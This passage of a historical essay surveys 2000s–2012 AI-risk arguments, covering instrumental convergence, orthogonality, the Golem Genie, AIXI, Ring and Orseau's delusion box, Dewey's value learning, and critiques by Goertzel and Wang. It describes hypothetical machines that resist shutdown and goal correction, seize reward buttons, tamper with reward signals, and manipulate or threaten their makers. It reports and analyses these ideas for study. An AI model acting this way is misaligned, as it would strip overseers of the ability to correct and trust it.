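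Bostrom allowed for a few cases in which a machine would change its goal on purpose. Most were obscure. For example, a machine very short of storage might delete the parts of its goal it never expects to use. The researcher Carl Shulman had suggested a more realistic case, in which a machine gives itself a desire for revenge and shows this to its rivals. A rival who knows that the machine will retaliate at any cost has a reason not to attack. Bostrom added that a machine may also change its goals to satisfy other agents who care what those goals are. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, whom they may not particularly value yet but expect to love for its own sake once it arrives. A machine's makers are among those who care about its goals, so in principle they could give it a reason to accept correction. But unless it wanted to become a different sort of agent, it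 would accept only changes that served its old goal.

Bostrom called the general idea the instrumental convergence thesis and worded it more carefully than Omohundro had. He argued that some intermediate aims are useful for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might overcome. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. His list included survival, greater intelligence and better technology. He thought that for software, keeping its goal unchanged could matter more than surviving, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to preserve any one copy.

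Bostrom argued that even a machine with a modest goal could keep acquiring resources. His example is a machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can check its count repeatedly. If each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, a one in a thousand chance of error falls to one in ten thousand, then to one in a hundred thousand, but never to zero. The machine therefore keeps checking and acquiring equipment to check with. This happens only if acquiring the extra resources has no downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do. If its goal included even a small penalty for each new piece of equipment, the penalty would eventually outweigh the benefit of another check. Bostrom also made an exception for agents with no easy way to expand, and he thought that rivalry between several superintelligences would complicate matters in ways nobody yet understood.

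Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the argument about switching off the chess robot, while some people at his lectures had stood up red-faced and screaming. The argument is simple, but it holds only if the robot's goal gives no weight to its makers' wish to be able to switch it off. Whether the makers would leave that wish out of the goal depends on how well they can write one.

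Protecting a goal is also harmless, and even desirable, if the goal is good. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* says that an AI's values become permanently fixed once it is intelligent enough to guarantee the results of its own improvements. In the best case, a friendly machine keeps its values through a billion successive changes to itself, but the same stability would preserve a mistake in an AI's values.

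### Intelligence without good values

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. For example, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. It would not necessarily notice that this goal is foolish and drop it, although many people expect that a sufficiently intelligent machine would.

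Bostrom thought intuition was a poor guide to such minds because people have met only a small cluster of the possible ones. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but someone looking at their brains side by side might not be able to tell whose was whose. Even an intelligent alien would have evolved and might well care about food, injury or its offspring, but a machine need not care about any of these. Muehlhauser and Helm replied similarly to the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, who had suggested that machines might be more moral than people, partly because people with higher IQs tend to commit less crime. They answered that this pattern may come from how human minds and societies work, so it is weak evidence about machines.

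Bostrom also drew on David Hume, who held that a belief, even one about what would be good, cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, a machine could learn everything about its makers' wishes and still have no motive to fulfil them. But Bostrom did not want the thesis to depend on Hume. He argued that even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire could outweigh them, or a machine could be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. A machine might also be so alien in design that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires.

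Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. To show how little this definition requires, he used a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he will choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest discomfort on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be an excellent planner, and skill at planning is what would make a machine powerful. For the same reason, he thought his thesis could survive the discovery of objective moral truths. A machine might plan better than anyone else even if it lacked whatever faculty a mind needs to grasp those truths fully.

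The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have questioned this narrow definition. Häggström (2021) explains in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a superintelligence is supposed to outperform people in virtually every domain, while the orthogonality thesis needs only skill at reaching a given goal. A mind better than people at everything would presumably also be better at considering which goals are worth having. But the objection succeeds only if thinking about goals would change the one the machine acts on. The machine could reason about ethics as well as any philosopher and still choose whatever action scored highest on its original goal.

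*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence and values altogether and describes paperclip scenarios as highly unrealistic. It argues that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built into it. This is a reason to doubt that real minds combine intelligence and goals at random, but it does not refute Bostrom. He had already granted that evolved creatures would have predictable motives and was asking what other kinds of mind someone could build.

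The thesis also claims less than it may appear to. Bostrom excluded minds too simple to hold a complicated goal, as well as minds that badly want to be stupid, since they would not stay intelligent for long. In a footnote he added that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a superintelligence a particular goal. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version, in which nearly any level of intelligence is compatible with nearly any goal in every environment, from a weak version, in which each pairing only has to be possible in some environment. The weak version is easy to accept, but designers can learn almost nothing from it about the particular machine they are building. Showing that there is a real danger also requires showing that bad goals are likely. On this Bostrom said only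 that a goal like calculating the digits of pi would probably be easier to build in than one that resembles human values.

*Complexity of value*, a later explanation of Yudkowsky's idea, gives a reason to expect a bad goal to stay bad as the machine improves. Methods for finding the truth about one kind of problem tend to work on others. For example, human brains evolved for hunter-gatherers' problems, yet people can understand general relativity. If values have no comparable common core, a machine that has learned to act well in three kinds of situation may act badly in a fourth. Greater intelligence would then make the machine better at predicting what people want without improving its goal.

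### Why the written goal would be wrong

Yudkowsky took the problem of specifying a goal to an audience that wanted to build general AI with his AGI-11 paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (Yudkowsky, 2011). The paper is a six-page version of the longer *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*. He wrote it for people who answered the problem of Friendly AI with a simple design, and for those who thought that constraining our creations was unnecessary or wrong.

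Yudkowsky took much of the argument from his earlier essays and returned to the exchange with Hibbard. He also cited the philosopher William Frankena, whose list of things people value for their own sake includes life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. Yudkowsky compared a designer's almost complete list to dialling nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which may not connect the caller to someone 90 per cent similar to him. Issawiki's *One wrong number problem* quotes the passage and notes that he has used the same image for sudden jumps in technology. The comparison illustrates his claim better than it supports it. Phone companies do not give similar people similar numbers, so a nearly correct number is worthless, but a nearly complete list of values may be worth a good deal if the values add together.

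People who objected to constraining machines often imagined a galaxy full of strange beings with their own purposes, and saw no reason to impose human prejudices on them. Yudkowsky had written in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* that a future without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals" would contain almost nothing of worth. He had no objection to such beings, but thought most arbitrary goals would produce something sterile and boring instead.

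Still, the 2011 paper described Friendly AI as solvable, though not simply. Yudkowsky recommended a machine that knows a great deal about people, one that would learn human values in detail, inherit them, and then refine them by reflection.

Muehlhauser and Helm approached the problem through moral philosophy, pointing out that moral theories keep running into counterexamples. If only pleasure matters, everyone ought to plug into a machine that supplies it. A theory of duties may imply that someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch must not stop to save the victim of a car crash. Philosophers can tolerate such results, but the superintelligence that Muehlhauser and Helm imagined, the Golem Genie, would enforce a theory everywhere and forever. They named it after the golem of Jewish folklore, which follows orders exactly and in one version polishes a dish until it is as thin as paper.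 Refusing to give the genie a theory would not help, because it would then adopt the first logically coherent one that anyone stated to it.

They blamed the danger on two properties of the genie. Its "superpower" lets it reshape the world by methods so efficient that nobody expects them. Its "literalness" makes it ignore common sense and the subtlety of human values.

The goal of maximising pleasure shows how the two work together. The goal doesn't require that the pleasure belong to people, so the genie could fill the universe with copies of the smallest mind able to feel it, each repeating a single experience for ever. If "pleasure" covers any reward signal, including one in software, those minds need only set their signal to the highest number they can. The paper predicts that the goals of minimising suffering and satisfying desires would end just as badly, the first in painless extinction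 and the second in mass rewiring of people's brains. A human government that adopted any of these theories would run out of power long before it reached such results. The genie would not, so theoretical faults that were once mostly academic would become disastrous.

Muehlhauser and Helm did not think that rules would solve the problem. If a rule is separate from the machine's goal, the machine can delete the code that contains it or build another machine without it. If the rule is part of the goal, its terms need definitions. "Do not harm humans" depends on what counts as harm, and defining harm as pain in the brain runs into the same problem as defining good in terms of pleasure. They also rejected machines that learn ethics from examples, retelling the story of the neural network and the tanks, and concluded that a goal must be explicit to be safe. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with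 Yudkowsky's advice that the machine should learn its values.

They acknowledged that a few bad outcomes do not rule out every moral theory. They listed 13 more theories that they had no space to examine, including contractarian and Kantian ones, and invited readers to imagine a superoptimizer enforcing them.

### What people know about their own values

Muehlhauser and Helm turned to psychology for stronger evidence. In one experiment, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked for his reasons, but sometimes used sleight of hand to give him the other one. Very few of the men noticed. The others explained a choice they had not made. One might say he liked the woman's smile, for instance, when the woman he had picked looked solemn. Another study involved a patient whose brain halves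 were no longer connected. Researchers showed the word "walk" only to the right half, and he got up and walked. When they asked why, he answered with the left half that he wanted a drink from the fridge. People's moral judgements also seem to depend on things they would not give as reasons, such as the smell of fresh bread.

Neuroeconomics, which studies how the brain makes choices, offered a more detailed picture. Scientists have found neurons in primates whose firing rates track the expected value of each available action. In some situations the brain picks the action with the highest value, and in others it picks the first one to pass a threshold. At least two systems contribute to these values. A "model-free" system values actions by the rewards they brought before, while a "model-based" system values them by their predicted outcomes. The values also depend on circumstances, such as whether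 a person already owns the object being valued.

These findings are about the people who would build a superintelligence, not about how the machine would behave. Someone who cannot explain why he chose a photograph probably cannot write down everything he wants from the future. But the experiments do not show that his values are complex, since someone with simple values could also describe them badly. Complicated machinery in the brain does not prove that people want complicated things, either.

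Muehlhauser and Helm also found some hope in the same research, because the model-based system may contain a fairly consistent utility function that habit and impulse hide. An earlier method for learning a person's preferences had treated inconsistent choices as random deviations from an underlying preference. Muehlhauser and Helm proposed using neuroscience to predict when the cruder system would override the model-based one, so that researchers could allow for its influence.

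As a remedy, Muehlhauser and Helm favoured ideal preference theories, which define what is good for people as what they would want under better conditions, such as knowing more and having resolved the conflicts among their desires. For example, Mary wants cake but wishes she didn't, and a sociopath reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. A machine that followed their ideal preferences would take these wishes into account. Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition is one such theory. Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that extrapolation would make people's values simpler and more alike. If two people want to worship different gods and both learn that neither god exists, they may have less to disagree about.

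They proposed defining a procedure for finding the good instead of defining the good itself. They left many questions open, including whose values to extrapolate, which procedure to use, and whether a computer could carry it out without doing unacceptable harm. If the makers got the procedure wrong, the superintelligence would follow it as exactly as it would follow a bad moral theory.

### Does the machine have to be literal-minded?

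A machine that worked out ideal preferences would have to understand people extremely well. It would need to predict, for example, what Mary would want if she thought about cake more carefully than she ever has. Yet the Golem Genie is supposed to be dangerous partly because it lacks common sense.

Muehlhauser and Helm define common sense as a set of psychological adaptations that humans have and an artificial mind may lack. Some supply knowledge, such as the fact that someone who asks for a clean dish wants to have a dish afterwards. Others supply motives, such as wanting to give people what they had in mind. A golem without the knowledge ruins the dish by mistake, while one that lacks only the motive keeps polishing even though it knows the owner will be upset.

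Their chapter contains both kinds of golem. In the tank story, the network had learned the wrong pattern, and pictures taken in more varied weather would have helped. But they also compare a machine that gets around its rules to a lawyer who exploits loopholes, and a good lawyer usually knows what the law was for.

On Bostrom's account, a superintelligence is unlikely to be an ignorant golem, because he counts prediction as part of intelligence, and a machine that kept misjudging how its makers would react would be bad at prediction. His machine that calculates the digits of pi might cooperate with people as long as this produced more digits, and destroy them once it expected that to produce more. To time this well, it would need a good idea of what people can do and will tolerate.

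A machine could understand its makers perfectly and still satisfy all four premises, though Loosemore would later attack that combination as incoherent. The goal, however, must be literal, so the makers' intentions are not part of it unless it refers to them.

That makes the argument depend more on the premise that the makers will write the goal imperfectly. If they could write a goal that correctly referred to what they meant, the machine's growing knowledge of people would supply the details they had left out. The complexity of human values does not rule out such a goal, because the goal could be short. Completing the argument requires showing that the makers could not write it reliably, or would have to write it too early.

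A seed AI, still early in its development, might not understand what "what we meant" refers to, and might attach the phrase to something else. By the time it was intelligent enough to recognise the mistake, it would already be protecting the mistaken goal, so the error could become permanent. Designers might avoid this by letting the machine learn a great deal about people before its goal became fixed, which would fit Yudkowsky's advice to rely on detailed learning from human values.

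## Formal models of agents that seize their reward or learn what to value, 2011 to 2012

Yudkowsky advised that a machine should learn human values, but he left open how its learning would change its goal. A few researchers tried to write designs for such a machine as equations. Hibbard later counted three papers at AGI-11 that used the mathematics of rational agents to analyse how an AI might fail to do what its designers intended. These papers built on AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter first described in 2000.

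AIXI is a reinforcement learning agent. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a number called the reward. An agent playing chess might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. AIXI's only task is to maximize its total future reward. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, explains that people will eventually supply the rewards because "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

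AIXI does not know what sort of world it is in. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and rewards, discards those that contradict its experience, and gives shorter programs more weight. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, fits the full definition on one line. In a simplified form, the agent gives each action *a* a score and takes the action with the highest one:

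Score(a) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × R(q, a)

The sum runs over every program *q* that fits the agent's past. ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits, and R(q, a) is the total future reward if *q* describes the real world and the agent starts with *a* and plans well afterwards. Suppose only two programs remain, 10 and 12 bits long. The shorter one gets four times the weight, so the agent treats it as 80 per cent likely. An action that earns 10 points in the first world and none in the second is worth 8 on average. The agent prefers it to an action that earns 5 in the first and 15 in the second, which is worth 7.

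No agent earns more reward than AIXI on average across all computable worlds, weighted in this way, although another agent may do better in a particular world. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) therefore still describes AIXI as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could finish the calculation, but by 2012 a rough approximation had learned to play noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without knowing the rules in advance.

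AIXI was useful to the debate because it would learn whatever its observations could reveal about people. If it still did something its makers hated, it would probably not be out of ignorance.

### The delusion box

Hutter had recognized in 2003 that an agent more intelligent than its teachers might manipulate or threaten them to get more reward. It might also tamper with the reward signal directly, which researchers call wireheading, after laboratory rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire. Hutter thought AIXI would probably resist wireheading because it would be unlikely to survive long enough to benefit, the same reason most people avoid hard drugs. But according to *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

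In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau formalized the question by placing an imaginary "delusion box" between the agent and the world. With each action, the agent can send the box a small program that alters what the world sends back before it reaches the agent. The box represents any way the agent could tamper with its input, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward.

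Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, and the agent believes with probability *p* that the box exists. If it sets the box to report a reward of 1 every time, it can expect at least *p* per cycle. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most p × r + (1 − p), where *r* is the average reward it could earn honestly if the box exists. The calculation generously assumes that the agent would earn the full reward in any world without a box. Using the box is better once

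p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that can earn a reward of 0.5 without the box will use the box once it is 67 per cent sure that the box exists. For an agent that can earn 0.9, the threshold is 91 per cent. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this sure. Only an agent that already earns the maximum reward has no reason to use the box.

They compared this agent with three others that plan in the same way but score themselves differently. A goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to succeed early, so it uses the box to fake the shortest series of observations that would count as success. A prediction-seeking agent gets a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, so it uses the box to make its observations easy to predict. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible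 worlds as it can, has a reason not to use the box constantly, because it learns nothing about the world from observations it wrote itself.

Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent might be the best basis for general AI. Such an agent would behave as designed, but its design includes nothing about people. If a disaster would be more informative than ordinary life, the agent would have a reason to cause one.

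In the second half of the paper, the world can also overwrite the agent's code. In one simple case, the code either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton", which repeats one action forever and sets the box to report zero. An intact reward-seeking agent can give itself a reward of 1 in every cycle, so earning the maximum reward and keeping its code intact become the same task. This weakens Hutter's comparison with drugs, because the agent can fake its reward and still receive all its other observations, so it can still notice threats and deal with them. Like Omohundro's chess robot, which protected itself to keep playing chess, this agent would protect itself, but it would do nothing useful.

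Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because they had not formally proved all of them. The results also concern agents that pursue reward by definition. A program trained with rewards may end up pursuing something else, and researchers have since investigated this possibility in language models.

Muehlhauser and Helm cited this work when they set reward-seeking agents aside. They added that such an agent might never become superintelligent, because it has no model of itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware. That is a fair criticism of the original AIXI, which is separate from the world it acts on, but it does not apply to the agent in the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, which protects its code because the code is part of the world.

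### Learning what to value

Daniel Dewey presented *Learning What to Value* (2011) for the Singularity Institute at the same conference. He wanted to know which design would keep an extremely intelligent agent doing what people intended, and he first argued that a reward maximiser would not behave as intended.

Suppose the owner of a cleaning robot presses a reward button whenever the room is clean. The owner means each press as a message about the room, but the robot's formula contains only the number that the press sends. A press is worth the same whether the robot cleans the room, hides the dirt, frightens the owner or presses the button itself. While the robot is weak, cleaning may be its easiest way to get a press. Once it can take the button, it no longer needs to clean. The robot may know exactly what the button was for, but this knowledge affects its choices only if it helps to get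 more presses.

Dewey considered replacing the reward with a utility function that the agent applies to its own expected future. In April 2011 Tyler (2011) posted the abstract of Dewey's paper to an online discussion group, where Curt Welch objected that Dewey was describing reinforcement learning machines without realising it. Welch argued that some part of the hardware has to calculate the utility, and that an intelligent agent could tamper with that part just as it could with a reward button. Dewey answered that the agent would judge the tampering by its present utility function and would normally have no reason to do it, much as Omohundro had argued about changes of goal.

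This reply explains why the agent would leave its utility function alone, but somebody still has to write the function. Dewey's alternative was an agent that is uncertain which function is right and learns from experience. It has a pool of candidates, and a rule that gives each one a probability based on everything the agent has done and observed. It scores an action like this:

Score(a) = Σ P(h | a) × [Σ P(U | h) × U(h)]

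Here *h* is a possible history of the agent's actions and observations, including future ones, and *U* is a candidate utility function. The outer sum runs over histories and the inner sum over candidates. In Muehlhauser and Helm's picture, what the machine learned about people improved its predictions but left its goal as the programmers wrote it, whereas the term P(U | h) in Dewey's formula lets the same evidence change what the agent pursues.

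*Value learners & wireheading*, a later critique, illustrates the idea with a drone delivering a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. One candidate function gives 1 point for delivery to the home and the other gives 1 point for delivery to the workplace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drone starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. If it flies straight to either place, it expects 0.5 points. It could first check the customer's calendar, which is right 90 per cent of the time, at a cost of 0.1 points for the delay. If the calendar says "home", the probability of the home function becomes

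(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The drone then flies home and expects 0.9 points. It expects the same if the calendar says "work", so checking is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 points, and the drone checks. It must judge each future by what it would believe about the customer's wishes in that future. If it used its starting probabilities throughout, both destinations would still look worth 0.5 after the check, so it would not check.

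If the drone can edit the calendar, writing "home" gains it nothing, because its history includes the edit, and an entry it wrote itself is no evidence of where the customer is. *Superintelligence 21* illustrates the same contrast with a person who says "friendly" to approve of an AI's actions. A reinforcement learner would try to make the person say it as often as possible, while a value learner treats the word as a clue about what to value. The value learner may even do something it expects no praise for, if it thinks the values it has learned support the action.

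The protection is only as good as the rule for weighing evidence. Suppose the designers count any "home" entry in the calendar as proof that the home function is right, whoever wrote it, and deliveries to work are slow and earn only 0.6 points. A drone that always knew the right destination and delivered there would average 0.8 points, but one that wrote "home" in the calendar before every trip would score 1 each time, even though half its customers would get no food. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, later worked out when agents have a motive to steer their own learning like this, and Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, proposed using rewards themselves as evidence about the right utility function.

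*Value learners & wireheading* also points out that an agent using Dewey's formula still maximises one fixed function of histories, because the part in square brackets is just a number for any complete history. The makers have to specify that function by choosing the candidates and the rule for weighing them. This may well be easier than listing everything people value, since the details can come from observation. Dewey claimed only that the conditions for a well-behaved value learner were "in some ways less demanding" than those for other designs.

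Dewey reported afterwards that most people at the conference understood why powerful reinforcement learners would behave badly, but almost nobody seemed convinced that the problem was urgent or solvable.

### Hibbard's second attempt

Hibbard, who had once proposed rewarding machines for human smiles, offered a different fix in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He kept a single definition of the goal but applied it to the agent's model of the world instead of its raw observations. The agent first learns this model from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world the model describes.

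He compared this with caring about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but because he could not hear them, he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. Since he cared about the dogs and not about a pleasant view of them, he had a reason to avoid anything that would leave him mistaken about how they were doing.

One of his two worked examples has a switch that the agent observes through a sensor. The switch keeps its setting for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores a point whenever it predicts the next setting correctly. After a training period it knows the timing, so it is certain of three predictions in every four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875. It can also overwrite the sensor's reading, which works like a delusion box, but then it loses track of the real switch and its average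 falls to 0.5, so it leaves the sensor alone.

Hibbard acknowledged that two examples do not prove the point for agents in general. In a perfectly predictable world, an agent with an accurate model would have no further need to observe it. The agent's actions in the examples also have no effect on the switch, so the examples show why an agent would want to see the world accurately but do not test how it would act in a world it could change.

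The designers also have to define the goal before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard's example is a utility function that gives 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designers might supply a name, an address and photographs, and the agent would later look for a match in its model. Hibbard warned that it might not find one. Matching the description to the wrong thing could be worse. An agent with a badly described goal of human happiness might manufacture smiling faces, which would be real rather than imaginary, and its model would record them accurately. Hibbard also proved that, under certain assumptions, his agent would never choose to change its utility function, so it would not correct a bad description.

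### What counts as evidence of intent

Dewey's equation includes a probability for each candidate utility function but no method for assigning those probabilities. *Superintelligence 21* lists the starting probabilities, and the kinds of function they should cover, as subjects for further research. The mathematics of AIXI-like agents with general utility functions took much longer to develop. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which names Hibbard's proposal among its predecessors, appears to be the first work to define a broad class of such functions rigorously.

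The harder problem is how to interpret what people do. Suppose a man says he wants to stop smoking and then lights a cigarette. His words favour a candidate function that values his health, but his action favours one that values the cigarette. To weigh the two, the agent needs an assumption about how often people act against their own values. It can't get that assumption by watching him smoke more cigarettes, because each one raises the same question of whether he is acting against his values.

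The drone needed a similar assumption, that the calendar was right nine times in ten. Its makers could test that figure by checking where the customers were, but they can't check what the smoker really wants in a comparable way, because anything he tells them is more evidence of the same kind.

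## AI researchers and economists who rejected the picture, 2010 to 2012

Dewey and Hibbard proposed different formulas for a machine's goal, but both assumed it would have one. Ben Goertzel and Pei Wang, who were trying to build general AI, expected a machine to get much of its character from living among people. The economist Robin Hanson thought no single machine would get far enough ahead for its goal to determine the future. All three accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous but objected to the Institute's account of how it would develop. Karnofsky instead asked whether advanced AI had to be an agent at all, and Loosemore asked whether the imagined machine made sense.

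### Goertzel and the random mind

Goertzel, who had founded the AGI conference series and ran the AI company Novamente, was one of the Institute's advisers. He had also held the title of its director of research while it helped to fund OpenCog, his open-source AI project. When he blogged about OpenCog in 2010, readers influenced by the Institute told him he would kill everyone if he succeeded. One wrote that going ahead without complete certainty of safety amounted to committing the Holocaust.

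Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, answered that he had never seen a clear argument for this view, so he put one together himself. It has four steps:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift into having no respect for them.
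3. Once an AI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff", or sudden intelligence explosion, is fairly likely, and people could do little to stop it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed from these premises. He found the first plausible, though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring some empathy with it. He doubted the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they have changed over time and already take many forms. He expected gradual progress until a machine had obviously matched a highly intelligent person, and no hard takeoff before then. He thought researchers would have to experiment with early systems to find out whether a takeoff from an apparently friendly AI would end well.

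*Ben Goertzel* (2010), the LessWrong discussion of his post, includes a useful correction to the second step. One commenter wrote that the main worry was that programmers would underestimate how complex human-like values were and fail to build them into a machine, not that the values would drift once the machine had them. The history of human values does not resolve this worry, because every past change took place in people, who shared most of their psychology with those before them.

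Goertzel thought values were hard to state. He called them fuzzy and ever-shifting, and argued that people grasp them mainly through practice and empathy. He took this as a reason to give up on proofs of safety. A proof, he argued, could show only that a machine would pursue some precise goal, and nobody knew how to turn "safety" into one. The proof would also rest on current physics, which might change. He suspected that any powerful AI that could run on realistic hardware would be somewhat unpredictable. His own design for a provably safe AI, GOLEM, needed far too much computing power to build.

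He proposed starting with artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Once researchers had a theory based on the results, humanity could decide whether to build something superhuman, pause, or create an "AI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

This plan works only if the early systems don't take off on their own. Several LessWrong commenters compared them to ordinary software, which nearly always has bugs in the parts its makers have not tested. Another replied that the first version could have bugs as long as its makers increased its abilities in controlled steps and it could repair itself. But a machine with a bug in its goal would have no reason to repair that bug. Another commenter said that too much caution was also risky, because a less careful project would finish first.

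Goertzel returned to the argument about random minds in a written exchange with Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director. In Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012), *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, he recalled a 2010 class at Rutgers University where the Institute's Anna Salamon was a guest lecturer. According to Goertzel, she told the students that a superhuman AI built without an explicit theory of Friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would have effectively no chance of being friendly. He replied that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to build a mind with a roughly human-like architecture and friendly-looking goals, raise it with care and make it part of society.

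His objection defeats the argument in that form. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only one possible mind in a billion is friendly, but half the designs people would actually build are. The chance of a friendly AI is then one half, however rare friendly minds are among all possible minds. The Institute needed to show that designers who were trying to build a friendly machine would still fail. Yudkowsky meant his work on the complexity of value to show this, and it is a much better argument than the one about random minds. Goertzel had no evidence that a good upbringing would succeed. Parents start with a child who already has human emotions, and he did not show that his architecture would supply whatever makes an upbringing work.

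In Goertzel's account, Salamon then fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and the stakes were high. A commenter on LessWrong had already criticised this kind of reasoning when discussing the economist Martin Weitzman's work on climate change. Weitzman showed that when people are unsure which probabilities are right, the possibility of extreme disasters can make the expected cost infinite. Jim Manzi objected that, by this logic, someone who knew nothing should spend everything on the least understood danger.

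Muehlhauser said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the Institute, but conceded that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it to his satisfaction. He promised to write one for whatever he still believed after working through the details. Goertzel accepted the milder claim, in one of Muehlhauser's papers, that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value. He thought that was almost obvious, but wanted to know how the Institute got from "could" to "almost surely".

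### Whether a clever machine would keep a stupid goal

The two men also disagreed about Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Goertzel's own definition of intelligence, achieving complex goals in complex environments, allows for a brilliant machine that wants to turn every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. But he thought this was a stupid goal and doubted that such a machine could exist. He argued that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so a real machine would run partly on processes that no explicit goal controlled. As these processes interacted with the world, they might carry the machine away from some goals and towards others.

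In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel proposed an "Interdependency Thesis", which holds that particular levels of intelligence tend in practice to come with particular kinds of goals. He did not care whether any goal could in principle go with any level of intelligence. Muehlhauser returned to the argument that a machine would protect its goal, and suggested replacing the term "intelligence" with "optimization power", much as he and Helm had done with their "superoptimizer". Goertzel answered that describing a superhuman mind this way was like a dog describing a human as an "eating and mating power", which is accurate but leaves out most of what people do.

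He also found a gap in Bostrom's case for instrumental convergence. Even if some aims are useful for a wide range of goals, the machines people actually build may not adopt them, because that depends on the goals those machines have and the situations they are in.

Goertzel's thesis is about what is likely, so it needs evidence about real machines, and he admitted that he had no rigorous argument for it. He thought a superintelligence built to calculate the digits of pi would probably end up with a less idiotic goal, but this was a weak example because, as a reader pointed out, some people happily devote their lives to pi. Goertzel concluded that both sides relied mostly on intuition. In his view, the Institute could argue only that superhuman AI might plausibly kill everyone, and he could argue only that OpenCog might turn out benevolent if people raised it properly. He added that a rough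 intuition is often enough to start a project, but that stopping someone else's takes a far stronger argument or a good deal of hysteria.

### Wang and the education of a learning machine

Wang, a researcher at Temple University, defined intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. By this definition, AIXI is not intelligent, since it has unlimited computing power. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), he argued that most of the Institute's conclusions were about machines like AIXI and had little to do with the ones researchers were trying to build.

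In Wang's account, an adaptive system starts with some goals and uses its beliefs to derive others. A household robot whose first goal is to keep its owner healthy might learn that exercise helps, then adopt the goal of getting him out of the house, and later the goal of clearing away whatever keeps him in. Its beliefs come from limited experience and may be wrong, so a derived goal, which the designers did not choose, can conflict with the original one and may come to dominate the robot's decisions. The designers could make its behavior predictable by fixing its goals, knowledge and resources, but Wang thought it would then be an ordinary computer rather than an intelligent one.

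He concluded that a machine's morality would come mainly from its education. There is no way to design a safe AI, he wrote, just as nobody can require parents to have only children who will never become criminals. Researchers would have to learn how to teach an AI by working with "baby AGIs", so they could not settle the safety question beforehand. He therefore rejected Muehlhauser's proposal to speed up safety research and slow down research on AI's abilities.

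Muehlhauser answered that experience would change a machine's instrumental goals, which it adopts as means to other goals, but that an advanced machine would protect its final goals for the reason Bostrom gave. If a superintelligence's only final goal was to play through the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would succeed even if they couldn't predict each move. He agreed that Friendly AI looked impossible at the moment, but said that some of the work, such as finding out what people want, could start before a baby AGI existed. He also asked whether Wang's faith in more research extended to research on making bird flu deadlier.

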